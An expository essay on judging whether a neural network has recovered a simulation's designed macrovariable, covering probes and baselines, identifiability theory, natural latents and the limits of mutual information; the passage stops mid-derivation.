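# How to judge whether a learner has recovered a macrovariable built into a simulation

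## What it means for a learner to recover a variable built into a simulation

Many systems made of a very large number of parts can be summarised by a few high-level quantities. The standard example is the temperature of a gas, a single number that depends on the motion of every particle. For many purposes, such as predicting how hard the gas pushes on a piston, the temperature can stand in for all those motions. Researchers want to know whether a neural network trained only on the particles' motions recovers the temperature by itself. One way to find out is to simulate a gas at a chosen temperature, train a network on the particles, and look for the temperature in the network's internal activity. Opinions differ on how to look for it and what would count as finding it.

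### The experiment

A simulation's *microstate* is its full low-level state, such as the position and velocity of every particle. A *macrovariable* is a high-level quantity that summarises many low-level ones. In these experiments, the simulation's designer built it in and can compute it exactly. Many microstates share the same value of a macrovariable. For example, swapping the velocities of two identical particles does not change the temperature. The *learner* is the trained model, usually a neural network. Its *representation* of an input is the vector of internal activations (the numbers its units output) that the input produces at a chosen place in the network.

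Kuroyanagi and Yuge (2025), in *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics*, ran an experiment of this kind with entropy as the macrovariable. They simulated between 500 and 2,000 particles in an insulated two-dimensional box, pushed a piston in and pulled it out again, and at each pause took five snapshots in quick succession to form a short video. The learner received two videos from the same run and had to pick the later one. It had two identical halves, each of which reduced one video to a single number, and it picked the video with the larger number. The training included nothing about thermodynamics. The learner picked correctly 95% of the time on runs it had never seen.

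Entropy never falls in an insulated box, so a network that gave each video its entropy would do well at this task. Kuroyanagi and Yuge tested whether their network did this by plotting the single number it produced against the textbook entropy of a gas of mutually repelling particles. For any fixed number of particles, the points fell along a straight line, but each particle count needed its own slope and offset. The network had therefore recovered entropy on its own scale, and someone has to decide whether that is good enough. Kuroyanagi and Yuge had a reason to accept it, because in the axiomatic version of thermodynamics they used, the scale of entropy already depends on the choice of reference states.

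The researchers could make the comparison only because they had built the simulated gas themselves. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, point out that natural systems rarely come with an agreed high-level account to check against, and that human judgement is a poor substitute because people often prefer a convincing explanation to an accurate one. They cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor. Although the researchers could observe every part of the chip, their analyses failed to recover its meaningful high-level properties. The failure was recognizable because engineers had designed the chip and knew what the analyses should have found.

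A simulation's designer can list only the variables they thought of, and a learner may do its task equally well with a different summary. In that case, the learner has not recovered the designed variable, but it may still have learned something useful.

### Why the natural abstraction hypothesis needs the check

John Wentworth came to this problem from AI alignment research. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he proposed that, for most physical systems, a short summary holds everything relevant to what happens far away. He also proposed that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and that a wide variety of learners "learn and use" roughly the same ones. His example is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Chaos soon wipes out all information about the balls' positions and motion except for the quantities that never change: the total energy, the number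 of balls and the volume of the box. People care about trees and other people, not about particles, so if the hypothesis holds, it should be much easier to specify precisely what we want an AI system to care about.

Wentworth planned to test the part about convergence by training learners in simulated environments with known abstractions and looking for those abstractions inside the learners. This requires an efficient way to check whether a learner has learned a particular abstraction, which he listed as an unsolved problem. His eventual goal was an instrument, which he compared to a thermometer, that would find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form.

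Six months later, the experiments were still not feasible. In a September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth explained that computing which information survives at a distance requires high-dimensional integrals, which are generally intractable, and that the linear approximations he had planned to use as a shortcut had failed on chaotic systems. Work on the theory has continued, notably on what Wentworth and David Lorell call natural latents, but *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a review of alignment research, estimates that only one to ten full-time researchers are working on it.

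A designed macrovariable removes the need for the large computation, since the designer already knows the answer, but researchers still have to check whether each learner has recovered it. If the check is too easy to pass, every network would seem to have converged on the same variable, and the hypothesis would look true whatever the learners had done, while a check that requires too exact a match would make the hypothesis look false.

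### Three questions in one word

People who say that a network has "recovered" temperature may mean that temperature is present in the representation, that it is there in a convenient form, or that the network uses it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinctions for the word "representation" in *Use and usability*.

Presence is the weakest of these. An internal state carries information about temperature if it depends statistically on temperature. By that standard, as Baker and colleagues note, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A network can meet the standard just by passing its input on unchanged, since any information about temperature in the input is preserved.

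Form concerns how hard the information is to extract. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object a person is looking at, since everything later in the visual system depends on them, but no simple weighted sum of those signals gives it. Later brain areas reformat the same information until a weighted sum suffices. How hard the information is to extract always depends on the reader. Baker and colleagues give the comparison of an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its contents only for those who have the key. So an experimenter who fails to extract temperature from a representation with one kind of reader may still be able to extract it with another.

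If a learner uses temperature, changing the part of its representation that stands for temperature should change its output to match. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers fixed that unit at one value, the network wrote positive text, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote negative text. But a network could also hold a perfect model of the world in one part of its representation and something else in the other, with all later layers reading only the second part.

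Li and colleagues also put the first two questions into a formula. Write α for the process that turns the world into the learner's input, f for the part of the network that turns the input into a representation, φ for the function that gives the true value of the high-level variable, and g for the function that reads the variable from the representation. The representation contains the variable if

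φ(world) = g(f(α(world)))

holds to a good approximation for every state of the world. Without some restriction on φ and g this is nearly empty, because one could pick any g at all and declare whatever came out to be the variable. So both must come from classes of simple functions named in advance, such as linear ones. In a simulation φ is no trouble, since the designer wrote it. All the argument is about g, and about whether anything downstream depends on what g reads.

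Which of the three questions matters depends on the purpose. An engineer retraining a network for a new task needs the information in a convenient form, whether or not the network used it for the old task. Someone explaining the network's behavior needs to know what information it uses. Wentworth's hypothesis is worded "learn and use", so showing that the information is present is not enough to support it.

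### Four ways to hold a temperature

A small example makes the differences easier to see. A box holds 10,000 particles. Its temperature T and its volume V each take one of eight equally likely levels, 1 to 8 in the simulation's units, and the two are independent. For each box the simulation draws every particle's velocity (along one axis, to keep things simple) from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance T. A hotter box has the same average velocity, namely zero, and a wider spread. The learner receives the velocities, along with positions that show how large the box is. Suppose that four learners end up with these representations:

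| Name | What the representation holds | For a box with T = 2 and V = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | All 10,000 raw velocities | 10,000 numbers scattered around 0 with variance 2 |
| CUBE | T³ and V | 8 and 5 |
| MIX | T + V and T − V | 7 and −3 |
| UNREAD | T in a quiet coordinate that no later layer reads, beside a nuisance coordinate with nine times its variance | 2 and an unrelated number |

These examples are exaggerated, but training can push real networks in such directions. *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States* (2026) discusses learners that must reconstruct the microstate from a compact representation. When the representation has limited capacity, that task can favour microscopic details with high variance over the information needed to predict the large-scale behaviour. Such training can therefore lead a learner to copy velocities, or to encode irrelevant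 coordinates with high variance instead of an important one with low variance.

A reasonable person could defend several different answers to which of the four learners have recovered T, and each test of recovery amounts to choosing one. Averaging the squared velocities in COPY gives T to within a percent or two, but the same calculation works on the input without a learner. CUBE has a different value for every temperature, but equal steps in temperature do not produce equal steps in that value. In MIX, half the sum of the two coordinates is exactly T, but neither coordinate follows T alone, since a change in volume moves both. UNREAD holds T undistorted in its own coordinate, but deleting that coordinate would not change the learner's output. For the other three, the stored numbers alone do not show what later layers do with them.

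### What a score is worth

Many of the tests begin with a *probe*: a separate model that an experimenter trains to predict the macrovariable from the representation while the learner stays fixed. The usual mark for the prediction is R², the share of the variable's variance that the prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction) / (variance of T)

In the example, T has a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 5.25. A probe that ignores the representation and always answers 4.5 has a mean squared error of 5.25, so its R² is 0. A probe that is typically off by half a level has a mean squared error of 0.25 and an R² of about 0.95. A perfect probe has an R² of 1. Because R² divides the mean squared error by the variance of T, the same half-level error would give a much lower R² in a simulation where T hardly varied.

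The experimenter has to compute R² on held-out data, meaning cases that were not used to fit the probe, because a probe can memorise noise in the cases it was fitted on. With COPY, for example, a probe that predicts T as a weighted sum of the 10,000 velocities might be fitted on 5,000 boxes. It has more adjustable weights than boxes, so it can match T exactly in every one of them, for an R² of 1. On new boxes it does worse than always answering 4.5, so R² is below zero.

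Holding out single snapshots may not be enough either, since two snapshots from the same run resemble each other in ways unrelated to the macrovariable. Kuroyanagi and Yuge split their data by run, using 336 of 448 simulated runs for training, 56 to monitor training and 56 for the test. They also restarted runs with new microscopic details but the same energy, volume and particle count. The learner's outputs for the matching states agreed with an R² of 0.995, so it had largely ignored the irrelevant microscopic details.

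Even a correctly measured R² of 0.95 means little unless we know what score is possible without learning. Part of that baseline comes from the raw input. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input would have produced it. As a warning, they give the example of a system that the learner observes one number at a time. By Takens's theorem, a long enough window of these readings generally contains a smoothly distorted copy of the system's whole hidden state, so finding that copy inside a network may show only that the network received long enough windows.

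In the box of particles, this floor depends heavily on the kind of probe. Velocities average zero at every temperature, so no weighted sum of them predicts T, and the floor for linear probes is 0. If the probe can square the velocities first, the floor rises to 0.999. COPY's score equals the floor for every probe by construction.

The rest of the floor comes from the network's structure. A *random baseline* is the same test run on an untrained network, or on noise. An untrained network computes many arbitrary nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function, including the one the experimenter is looking for. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) measured how wide a network must be for this to happen. They scrambled two hidden variables through 256 fixed random cosine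 waves and fed the result to a small network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, linear probes recovered both variables with an R² close to 1, which left almost no room for training to improve the score.

The floor, meaning the score probes reach on an untrained network, varies widely. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes linear probes on a network that builds candidate drug molecules. The probes scored 0.586 on drug-likeness with the trained network and 0.581 with an untrained copy, and the untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network for every chemical property tested. Training had added almost nothing that the probes could detect. The difference was much larger for Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that small nonlinear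 probes read the state of individual squares from it with error rates as low as about 2%, while similar probes failed on a randomly initialised network. This difference between the two networks is much better evidence of learning than the low error rate alone.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for routinely comparing results with those from a randomised network. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotion in a dead salmon. Correcting for the number of comparisons removed them. That correction is often not enough for neural networks, because some effects are well above chance but unremarkable compared with those in a randomised network. The paper also suggests finer baselines, such as resetting only one block of the network or using a partly trained copy. Each isolates a different way to score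 well without recovering the variable.

The learner's score also has a ceiling, set by the best prediction anyone could make from what the learner saw. The particles' velocities are a random sample, so they determine T only approximately. With 10,000 particles, the average squared velocity typically misses T by about 1.4%, and the ceiling is an R² of at least 0.999. With 100 particles, the typical miss is 14%, and the same estimate reaches an R² of only about 0.90, or a little more if one uses the fact that T has just eight possible levels. A score of 0.90 is therefore close to the ceiling with 100 particles, but with 10,000 it means the learner has lost information that could be recovered by averaging the squared velocities.

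## Recovery up to which transformation

Before scoring any of the four learners, an experimenter has to decide which differences between a representation and the designed variables to ignore. CUBE holds the cube of the temperature T, and MIX holds the sum and difference of temperature and volume. CUBE has recovered T if cubing counts as harmless, and MIX has recovered it if adding and subtracting variables counts as harmless.

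### A ladder of standards

Let z be the list of designed variables, here (T, V), and let r be the representation. If r depends only on z, then r = h(z) for some function h. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) define a learner as having recovered z *up to a class of transformations* if h belongs to that class. A larger class sets a looser standard. Five classes matter here.

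| Standard | Formula | A representation that meets it, for T = 2 and V = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | r = z | (T, V) = (2, 5) |
| Permutation and rescaling | r = PDz | (3V, −2T) = (15, −4) |
| A separate invertible function of each variable | rᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)) | CUBE: (T³, V) = (8, 5) |
| Invertible affine map | r = Az + b | MIX: (T + V, T − V) = (7, −3) |
| Any invertible map | r = h(z) | (T³ + V, T³ − V) = (13, 3) |

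In the formulas, D multiplies each variable by a nonzero constant, P reorders the variables, and π(i) is the variable that coordinate i depends on. A is an invertible matrix, and b is a vector of constants.

Equality is too strict for almost any purpose, since a variable recovered in different units would fail it. CUBE passes the standard that allows a separate function of each variable, because a cube root turns T³ back into T. It fails the affine standard, because an affine map turns equal steps into equal steps, and equal steps in T³ are not equal steps in T.

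MIX is the reverse case. Its matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), is invertible, but each of its coordinates depends on both variables. Neither of these two classes therefore contains the other, so they sit side by side in the middle of the ladder. The only transformations in both classes are combinations of reordering, rescaling and adding constants.

The entropy network of Kuroyanagi and Yuge is on the affine branch only as long as the number of particles stays fixed.

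COPY and UNREAD need an extra rule because their coordinates differ from the designed variables in number and kind. Joshi and colleagues let the experimenter select as many coordinates as there are variables to recover and ignore the rest. Under this rule, UNREAD meets even the strictest standard for T, though it has lost V. COPY fails every standard because no single velocity is a function of T.

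Invertibility also allows more transformations when a variable has separate levels. If temperature varies continuously, a continuous invertible function of it must always rise or always fall, so it either preserves or reverses the order of the temperatures. If temperature has only eight levels, an invertible function can also scramble their order, for example by turning 1 into 5, 2 into 1 and 3 into 8.

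### What the data cannot settle

A learner that sees only data, without labels for the true values, cannot meet some of these standards. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example of a non-identifiable model. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so μ cannot be determined from any number of results.

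*Independent component analysis* (ICA) is the attempt to recover independent hidden variables from observations that mix them. When the mixing is linear, the learner can recover the variables up to permutation and rescaling if they are not normal. A sum of independent variables is generally closer to normal than the variables themselves, so the learner can look for the combinations of observations that are furthest from normal. If the hidden variables are normal with equal variance, rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and the learner cannot tell from the data which rotation is correct.

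Nonlinear mixing destroys this result. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions. Their proof generalises a construction that Georges Darmois found in the early 1950s, which is easiest to see with people's heights and weights. Replace each person's height with its percentile in the population, and their weight with its percentile among people of exactly that height:

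y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

The second percentile is evenly spread from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of the first. The two percentiles together also determine the height and weight, so no information is lost. With more than two observations, each new percentile ranks a value among cases that match on all the earlier observations.

These percentiles are clearly not the hidden causes of body size. Starting with weight instead gives a different pair that is just as independent. Many more pairs come from plotting the two percentiles as a point in a square and moving the points in a way that preserves areas, for example by rotating each point around the centre through an angle that shrinks to zero towards the edge. The points stay evenly spread, so the new coordinates are also independent, but each depends on both of the old ones. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone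 Problem* (2019) explains in its proof outline that every such area-preserving map gives another solution.

Knowing how the true variables are distributed does not help, because one can stretch each percentile to fit any distribution. The construction produces independent coordinates even when the hidden variables are not independent, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out. Independent coordinates in a representation are therefore very weak evidence that the learner has found the designer's variables.

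In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to learners that are supposed to give each variable its own coordinate. They proved that for any two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many invertible functions leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. The data are the same whether the old or the new variables generated them, but a learner that separates the old variables mixes the new ones.

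The same thing can happen with discrete levels, as in the box of particles. Define T* = 2T + V and V* = T + V, where counting past 8 starts again at 1. A box with T = 2 and V = 5 then has T* = 1 and V* = 7. Each of the 64 combinations of T and V goes to a different combination of T* and V*, so the new variables are also independent, with eight equally likely levels each. Another designer could have written the simulation in terms of T* and V* and produced exactly the same boxes equally often. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to reshuffle the 64 combinations, and nearly all of them mix the two variables.

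In practice, a network that tends to learn smooth functions may still learn T rather than T*, because the spread of the velocities grows steadily with T but jumps around as T* increases. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem is about arbitrary data sets, while real ones may have structure that favours some solutions. But it would be unwise to count on this. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images, and the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels.

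### What extra assumptions buy

The percentile construction treats every observation as a separate draw, so using the order of observations in time can rule out false solutions. If a box's temperature and volume drift independently, its temperature now is independent of its volume at every earlier and later moment, and a false pair of variables would have to satisfy all of these conditions too. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that these conditions are enough to recover the variables up to their order and a rising or falling function of each. The proofs require each variable to depend strongly enough on its own past and to be far enough from normal. By this standard, CUBE would be an acceptable result but MIX would not.

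Known changes in the variables' distributions can do similar work. Suppose the data come in labelled segments, and in segment τ the log density of hidden variable sᵢ is bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_τ,ᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ), where only the number λ changes from segment to segment. The log density of an observation x is then

log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ [bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_τ,ᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ)] + log |det J(x)|

where the last term accounts for the way the mixing stretches space. Subtracting the same expression for segment 0 removes b and J, which are the same in every segment, and leaves Σᵢ (λ_τ,ᵢ − λ₀,ᵢ) qᵢ(sᵢ). Any rival solution has to give the same sums. If there are more segments than variables and the segments differ in enough ways, the equations force the rival's q's to be a linear mixture of the true ones, which linear ICA can undo.

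This recovers qᵢ(sᵢ), which may contain less information than sᵢ. In the simplest models, q is the square. Squaring loses no information about temperature, which is always positive, but it would erase the direction of an electric current. The result for current is not on the ladder, because squaring is not invertible for a quantity that takes both signs.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) replaced the segment label with any observed *auxiliary variable* that affects the hidden variables' distributions strongly and in varied enough ways. The method recovers each hidden variable up to a separate invertible function. A simulation's designer could easily supply an auxiliary variable, such as the range in which a thermostat was set, but the more closely it follows T, the less the learner has found for itself.

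A second set of measurements can serve the same purpose. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* proves this for two sensors that observe the same hidden variables through different distortions. If the sensors differ enough and their noise is small, a learner can again recover each variable up to a function of that variable alone. With infinitely many sensors and additive noise on each variable, only a scale and an offset per variable remain unknown.

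Sparsity assumptions restrict the mixing so that each hidden variable influences only some of the observations. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that a suitable sparsity condition gives recovery up to order and a separate function of each variable, without any auxiliary variable. In the box of particles, for example, temperature affects only the velocities and volume only the positions, whereas each coordinate of MIX affects both, so a preference for sparse influence would favour T and V over MIX. The first theorem in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives recovery up to any smooth invertible map, and adding independence and sparsity narrows this to a separate function of each variable.

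Theorems that reach the affine branch tend to be about agreement between two learners. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) discusses networks that score each possible output with a weighted sum of the representation, as many classifiers and language models do. If two such networks assign exactly the same probability to each output for every input, their representations are equal up to an invertible linear map, provided the representations and the weights vary in every available direction.

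The theorem applies only to networks whose probabilities are exactly equal. No two trained networks meet this condition, so the theorem alone does not imply that their representations will be linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of networks whose probabilities agree as closely as one likes, on average, even though no linear map turns one representation into the other. They also found substantial differences between networks that classified the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set about equally well.

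### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about Wentworth's hypothesis that different learners find the same abstractions. They consider two agents that make the same predictions using different internal variables, and ask when one agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's. They call an unobserved variable in an agent's model a *latent*.

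The observations can be split into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the velocities of two halves of the particles. A latent is a *mediator* if X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. It is *redundant* if either part alone is enough to work out its value. A *natural latent* is both. Temperature is approximately a natural latent in a gas at equilibrium, because any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and chaos makes well-separated chunks nearly independent once the temperature is known. In the example, 5,000 velocities give the temperature to within about 2%, which is almost always enough to tell the eight levels apart.

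The central theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant latent Λ′. For any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Since Λ′ is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, it must then be independent of itself, and only a constant is independent of itself. Each value of Λ therefore allows just one value of Λ′.

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately. The post *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof that covers them:

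H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains once B is known. I(X₁;X₂|Λ) is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known, which is zero for a perfect mediator. The proof divides the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after learning Λ into two parts. One part would remain after also learning X₁, and it is at most H(Λ′|X₁). The other part is the information about Λ′ that X₁ would add. Since X₂ nearly determines Λ′, X₁ can add information only by being informative about X₂ or by supplying what X₂ leaves undetermined, and these two possibilities give the other two terms.

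Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias is a perfect mediator between the two batches. The first batch's majority (heads or tails) is nearly redundant, since knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines this majority to within about 0.12 bits.

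If two latents are both natural, each determines the other, so their values match one to one. The theorem guarantees only this match, not that the latents are linearly related or that they put the temperatures in the same order. For the velocities alone, T, T³ and a code that lists the eight levels in random order are equally natural.

Including the particles' positions weakens the guarantee further. Two halves of the particles then have both T and V in common, so the natural latent is the combination of the two. The theorem fixes which of the 64 combinations a box has, but not how to divide that combination into temperature and volume, so CUBE, MIX and even the pair T* and V* all qualify. Natural latents therefore meet only the loosest standard on the ladder. To single out T, one has to choose observations that have only T in common.

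COPY shows that the theorem may require very little of a learner. The complete set of velocities is trivially a mediator between its two halves, so the theorem correctly implies that COPY determines T. Wentworth and Lorell use the same kind of trivial mediator to prove that only natural latents come with a guarantee. The other agent might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent, so a latent that is a function of every possible mediator must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

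A technical gap concerned quantities that the observations never fully determine. If T had varied continuously, the particles would always have left its later decimal places uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell's older definition, of *stochastic* natural latents, allows for this, and they conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one of comparable quality. Their first proof contained an invalid step, but a note on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announces a new proof a year later.

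### How much to forgive

The best argument for a loose standard is that the designer's choice of variables is partly habit. Physicists often use 1/T instead of the temperature T. For a fixed amount of an ideal gas, temperature and pressure describe the state as fully as temperature and volume do. Joshi and colleagues describe an electric circuit in which ambient temperature, resistance, current and voltage all influence the measurements, but two physical laws leave only two of them free to vary. Which ones to treat as basic depends on the task, and the representation alone can't determine it. A learner that recovered temperature and pressure would have the same information as one that recovered temperature and volume, so marking it down would penalise it for not matching the designer's preference. The non-uniqueness theorems strengthen this argument, because a learner given only the data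 can pass a strict test only if its own biases, or some special structure in the data, happen to favour the designer's choice.

However, an invertible map can hide a variable from every practical reader. A good cipher is invertible, yet it is designed to make its contents unreadable. For T and V, someone could decode an arbitrary scrambling with a table of 64 entries. With ten variables of eight levels each, the table would need more than a billion entries, and the experimenter would have to observe nearly every combination to fill it in. An affine map of ten variables has only 110 unknown numbers. Eleven well-chosen examples are enough to determine them, and the map then applies to combinations that nobody has observed. Wentworth wanted an instrument that finds abstractions in environments where nobody knows them beforehand, so there would be no true values from which to build a table. Content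 that no one can locate is also of little use for pointing an AI system at something people care about.

The strict side has the better argument about what is useful, but natural latent theory supports the loose standard. A successful test is therefore stronger evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than a failed test is against it. An experimenter who finds an invertible affine map from MIX to T and V has also met the loosest standard, which accepts any invertible map. But one who looks for an affine map from CUBE and finds none has ruled out only affine recovery. Nobody can try every invertible map, so a failed search is evidence against the hypothesis only to the extent that there was some other reason to expect a simple map.

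## Mutual information, and why a high value shows little

The loosest standard accepts any invertible map between a representation and the designed variables. Mutual information suits this standard because it ignores the form of the representation and measures only how much anyone could learn from it about the temperature, however long the calculation took.

### Three bits for every learner

The uncertainty about a variable is its *entropy*,

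H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the probability of level t. With eight equally likely levels the entropy is 3 bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions always identify the level. The *mutual information* between T and a representation R is the amount by which knowing R reduces this uncertainty, on average:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

A representation that recorded only whether T was above 4 would leave four equally likely levels, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so its mutual information with T would be 1 bit.

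All four learners score 3 bits, the maximum. CUBE, MIX and UNREAD determine T exactly, and the best guess of T from COPY's 10,000 velocities is wrong for fewer than one box in a million.

### Why no learner can beat its own input

Write X for the learner's input. Anyone who knows X can compute R, so being told R as well changes nothing, and H(T|X) = H(T|X,R). Someone who knows only R has to average over all the inputs that could have produced it. Averaging probability distributions never reduces uncertainty, so H(T|X,R) ≤ H(T|R). Subtracting both sides from H(T) gives the *data processing inequality*:

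I(T;R) ≤ I(T;X).

Applying an invertible function h to the representation R doesn't change its mutual information with T. Since h(R) is computed from R, it has no more information about T than R does. But R can also be computed from h(R) through the inverse, so the inequality holds in the other direction and the two amounts are equal. This is why cubing T or mixing it with V doesn't lower the mutual information.

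A learner that learned nothing and passed its input on therefore gets the highest possible score. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew the same conclusion about BERT, a language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence. Its representations cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself.

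Comparing the learner with an untrained network does not make the test more informative. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under mild conditions, standard language models almost surely give different texts different representations, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. They checked about 5 billion pairs of texts and found no pair with the same representation. They also reconstructed 100 texts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an older language model. When every text has its own representation in both networks, the trained and untrained networks have equal mutual information with any property of the text, so the difference between their scores is always zero.

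Even encryption leaves the score intact. Let B be 1 for a hot box (T above 4) and 0 for a cold one, and let K be the result of a coin toss, also 0 or 1. Suppose a learner stores K and, beside it, B XOR K, which is 0 if B and K are equal and 1 if they differ:

| B | Stored: K | Stored: B XOR K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each stored number is a fair coin toss at every temperature, so neither has any information about B by itself. No weighted sum of the two correlates with B either, so a linear probe has an R² of 0. But the box is hot exactly when the stored numbers differ, so together they have 1 bit of mutual information with B, as much as if the learner had stored B itself.

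Anyone with the key can undo this code in one step. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the harder case of a message encrypted with RSA. The encrypted message has the same mutual information with any label as the original, but no one with realistic computing power could predict anything from it without the key.

### Estimating it from samples

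In a real experiment nobody knows the exact distribution of R, so researchers estimate mutual information from samples. A common method divides the range of each activation into bins and counts how many samples fall into each bin. With eight equal bins, a coordinate that holds T gets the correct 3 bits. CUBE's coordinate runs from 1 to 512, and the four lowest temperatures (with cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64) all fall into the first bin, so the estimate drops to 2 bits. Separating the two lowest temperatures takes 73 equal bins. The binned estimate therefore depends on whether the coordinate holds T or its cube, although the true mutual information is the same for both.

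Many studies also estimate I(X;R), the information that a representation has about the whole input, to find out whether training compresses the input. This quantity is often meaningless for a network without internal randomness. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that it is infinite if the inputs vary continuously and the activation function is strictly increasing, like the S-shaped tanh, because an activation can store unlimited detail in its later decimal places. For a finite set of 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is almost always exactly 12 bits throughout training. (*Rectified* units, which output zero for every negative input, can discard information, and *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) shows that networks built from them can have finite values.)

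Earlier studies had plotted I(X;R) falling during training and taken this as evidence of compression. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the decline came from the binning. As training drew inputs of the same class closer together, more of them fell into the same bins, so the estimate fell even though the network had not lost the information. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) repeated such estimates with 30, 100 and 256 bins and found that they depended heavily on the number of bins.

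Adding noise to the activations makes the mutual information finite. In Goldfeld and colleagues' experiments, a little noise barely changed the number of errors in reading handwritten digits. However, the estimate then depends on the amount of noise, and multiplying all activations by ten before adding the noise would raise the estimate. The value describes the network itself only if the noise is part of how the network normally runs, as in the networks with continuous dropout that Adilova, Geiger and Fischer studied in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023).

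Anyone who wants a guarantee faces a further limit, which McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved. They considered any method that takes N samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, such a method will, with probability at least 96%, return no more than

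2 ln N + 5

nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The proof uses the birthday problem. Suppose that all N samples are different. They may come from a source with an unlimited number of possible values. But a source with only a few times N² equally likely values would usually produce no repeats either, and its entropy is not much more than 2 ln N. A method that must be safe for every distribution has to allow for the smaller source, and mutual information can never exceed the entropy.

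The limit hardly matters for T, since it is already about 18 bits with 50 samples. But certifying 100 bits of information about the microstate would take at least 90 trillion samples. The theorem does not apply to methods that assume something about the distribution, or to estimates without a guarantee.

Estimates without a guarantee can be badly wrong. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested popular methods on data whose mutual information the researchers had set. In one test, they paired images of handwritten digits so that their brightness levels shared 5 nats. The three methods that produced a result were off by between 0.93 and 3.49 nats. In another test, they compressed photographs to 16 numbers each. One method based on the distances between neighbouring points was accurate to 0.01 nats at every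 setting, while another method of this kind was off by the entire true value every time.

### What a low value shows

A low value shows more than a high one, because later processing cannot restore lost information. Suppose a learner kept only the average velocity of the particles. This average is close to zero at every temperature, and its mutual information with T is about 0.1 bits, because its spread is slightly larger in hotter boxes. No later layer or probe that receives only this average can recover the temperature.

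The difficulty is showing that the value really is low, since the easiest estimates are lower bounds. If a probe q gives a probability for each temperature level, then

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − average of [−log₂ q(T|R)].

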